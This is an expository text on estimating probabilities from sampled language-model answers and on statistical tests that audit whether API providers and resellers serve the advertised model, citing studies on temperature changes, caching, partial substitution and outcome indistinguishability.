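Probabilities counted from one set of samples are always consistent with one another. If two of ten sampled temperatures exceed 30 degrees, the other eight don't, and any temperature above 35 is also above 30. Probabilities from separate sets can be inconsistent, because a model asked ten times whether the temperature will exceed 30 degrees and ten times whether it will exceed 35 may answer "yes" more often for 35.

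Consistency is a weak test of accuracy. Ten samples of 50 degrees are perfectly consistent, and so are probabilities of 50% for every event and its opposite, but either report could be inaccurate.

### What a limited number of samples can't show

A sample set may miss a rare event. If a model gives an event a 1% chance, the probability that 100 independent draws all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, and a single appearance is still poor evidence of the probability the model gives it. Estimating a 1% probability to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 draws.

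If an event never appears in n draws, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's probability for it is below about 3/n, or 3% for 100 draws. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that resell access to AI models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues screened 3,332 answers to coding requests for harmful additions and confirmed none, which puts the rate below about 0.09% if the answers are independent. They caution that the answers were correlated and that an attack might appear only in situations they didn't test.

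Common events also take more draws than many users expect. Estimating a probability near one half to within 5 points takes about 385 draws, by the same formula as for resolved questions. With ten draws, the margin is about 31 points. These limits apply only to estimating the model's own distribution from draws. An explicit probability such as "1%" can be read from a single reply without sampling error, but testing it against what happens still takes many outcomes.

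### How a provider can alter a sample set

Suppose again that a model dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869 in 70% of runs and to 1859 in the rest, and that each answer depends on the choice of one token. A provider can change these frequencies without changing the model. The last column of the table shows how many draws an evaluator needs from both the provider and a trusted source to detect the change.

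| What the provider does | Share of answers that are 1869 | Draws from each source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | – |
| Lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 84% | about 130 |
| Raises the temperature from 1 to 2 | 60% | about 390 |
| Runs each request three times and returns the majority answer | 78% | about 420 |

The evaluator runs the same prompt under the stated settings and compares the new answers with the reported ones using a two-sample test. In one simple version, the evaluator pools all the answers, randomly splits them into two groups many times, and counts how often the groups differ at least as much as the original sets did. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the splits, the original sets probably come from different distributions.

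Comparing averages can fail to detect that runs are dependent. A provider might save computation by storing the first answer to a question and returning it to everyone who asks again. The frequencies would be right when averaged over many questions, but 200 answers to one question would contain only one draw. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing* that the provider Fireworks AI disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests.

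Deliberately placed members can also look right when pooled, so the evaluator should compare whole sets. In the temperature example, the ten members with the best plug-in CRPS always include exactly three above 30 degrees. Ten honest draws include exactly three about 25% of the time. An evaluator who requests five sets of honest draws would find exactly three in every set only about 0.1% of the time.

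An evaluator who has the model's weights and chooses the random seeds, the starting numbers for random draws, can repeat each draw. This is a stricter check than a two-sample test, which can't show that a particular set is the first one the provider drew. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts repeating draws with tests that only check whether outputs fit the right distribution. Its method compares the provider's tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same seed, and must allow for small numerical differences between computers.

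### Is the model the one advertised?

Several studies use such comparisons to test whether an interface serves the advertised model. Gao and colleagues compared interfaces for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released. They prompted each source to continue 25 Wikipedia excerpts and collected ten answers per prompt. Because long answers rarely match exactly, they counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. They used the maximum mean discrepancy to check whether answers from one source resembled each other more than they resembled answers from the other source.

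In simulations, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77%. The alterations included watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save computation. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, counting each company's offering of a model as a separate endpoint, and flagged 11. Each test cost less than a dollar.

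Perplexity failed every test. Its answers were less varied than those from the released weights. In one example, all three of its continuations gave the same publisher and year for a book, while those from the released weights did not. Anyone who measured confidence by answer frequencies from that endpoint would probably have found the model too certain.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses the idea behind the rank histogram. For each prompt, the evaluator gets one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, scores them all, and ranks the provider's answer among the local ones by score. If the models and settings are the same, every rank is equally likely.

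#### Honest providers also differ

A difference in distribution doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested providers of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Six of the 36 endpoints they classified seemed to ignore the requested temperature. Other providers may add instructions to the prompt or discourage repeated words. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the two tests above to tolerate such variation, neither test could detect from 200 requests that a provider was sending 10% of requests to another model.

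Their own method scores how surprising each answer is under the advertised model. It finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very surprising. When the main substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it 33% of the time for short Qwen answers and 89% for short Gemma answers. With longer answers, the rates were 69% and 100%. It flagged each ordinary honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. But it almost never detected one version of an older Qwen model in longer answers.

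The method is designed to tolerate a changed temperature, even though such a change could ruin a sample set. However, the fitted temperature can help detect the change. It averaged 0.498 for honest Qwen endpoints asked to use 0.5.

A substitute model is much harder to detect when the provider uses it for only some answers. Suppose the original model answers 1869 in 70% of runs and the substitute does so in 30%. About 20 draws from each source would detect a complete replacement. If the provider replaces only 10% of answers, the difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4, and detection takes about 2,100 draws from each. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls partial replacement dilution and points out that an auditor using a fixed number of queries can't know in advance whether a given dilution is detectable.

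#### Resellers of closed models

For closed models, an outsider has to use the developer's own interface as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of them by fingerprinting, which compares answers to selected prompts with a library of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised.

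They also tried the methods on endpoints whose true models they knew. Gao and colleagues' test missed 19% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 5% of the cases with no substitution, while fingerprinting missed 5% and wrongly flagged 3%. A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. All three resellers passed as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but accuracy on a set of medical questions was about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google.

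Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked 25 questions per model, five times each, and compared the share of right answers with the official share. At least one model differed at seven of the ten cheaper resellers and two of the ten others, but the gap between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the clearest cases, the share of right answers fell from 99% or more to about 41%.

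To see what the test could miss, they mixed official answers from Astra with answers from cheaper models.

| Share of Astra's answers replaced | Flagged when replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Flagged when replaced by GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 100% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These rates are probably optimistic, because Wu and colleagues chose questions that the cheaper models tended to get wrong. The test measures accuracy, so it could also miss a change that affects only how varied the answers are. When they repeated it 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. An evaluator who relies on a sample set should therefore run the test at about the same time as collecting the set.

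### Outcome indistinguishability

How much an outsider can detect depends on what the provider reveals. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) give a theory of this for yes-or-no events in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. They imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving five years. The board receives patient files with outcomes that are either real or simulated. For a simulated outcome, software draws "survived" with the probability that the program gave that patient.

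The program passes if no test in a chosen collection can tell the two kinds of record apart. For every test A in the collection,

|P(A accepts a real record) − P(A accepts a simulated record)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access:

| Level | What the board has besides files and outcomes |
|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The stated probability for each patient in the records |
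| Oracle access | The program's answer for any patient the board asks about |
| Code access | The program's code |

Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, but the program gives half of them 90% and the other half 10%, in a way that no test in the collection can work out from the files. About half the patients survive in both the real and the simulated records, so a board with no access to the program's probabilities can't tell the records apart. A board that sees the probabilities can do so by accepting every record with both a 90% forecast and a survivor, which covers 45% of simulated records but only 25% of real ones.

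Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the tests with no access is essentially equivalent to multi-accuracy, which requires the average stated probability to be about right in every subgroup the tests can pick out. Passing with sample access is essentially equivalent to multi-calibration, which requires the stated probabilities to be calibrated within each subgroup. Drawing separate reliability diagrams for men and women, or for winter and summer, is a simple version of this check.

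Oracle access allows stronger tests because the board can use the program's answers to easy cases to check its answers to harder ones. The board might lack the computing power to solve a hard case itself, but be able to reduce it to several easier ones and ask the program about those. Dwork and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that a program may have to be far more complex to pass such tests than to pass tests that use only sample access. They conclude that auditors of risk predictions should at least be able to query the program, not just see its past predictions.

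A program can pass without giving the true probabilities. If half the patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no available test can tell them apart, a program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival passes.

For a language model, an archive with one sampled answer per question and no probabilities corresponds to no access, and an archive of stated probabilities corresponds to sample access. Repeated draws for the same question fall between these two, because an outsider can estimate the model's probability from their frequencies only as precisely as the number of draws allows. A user who can ask the model new questions and get probabilities has oracle access.
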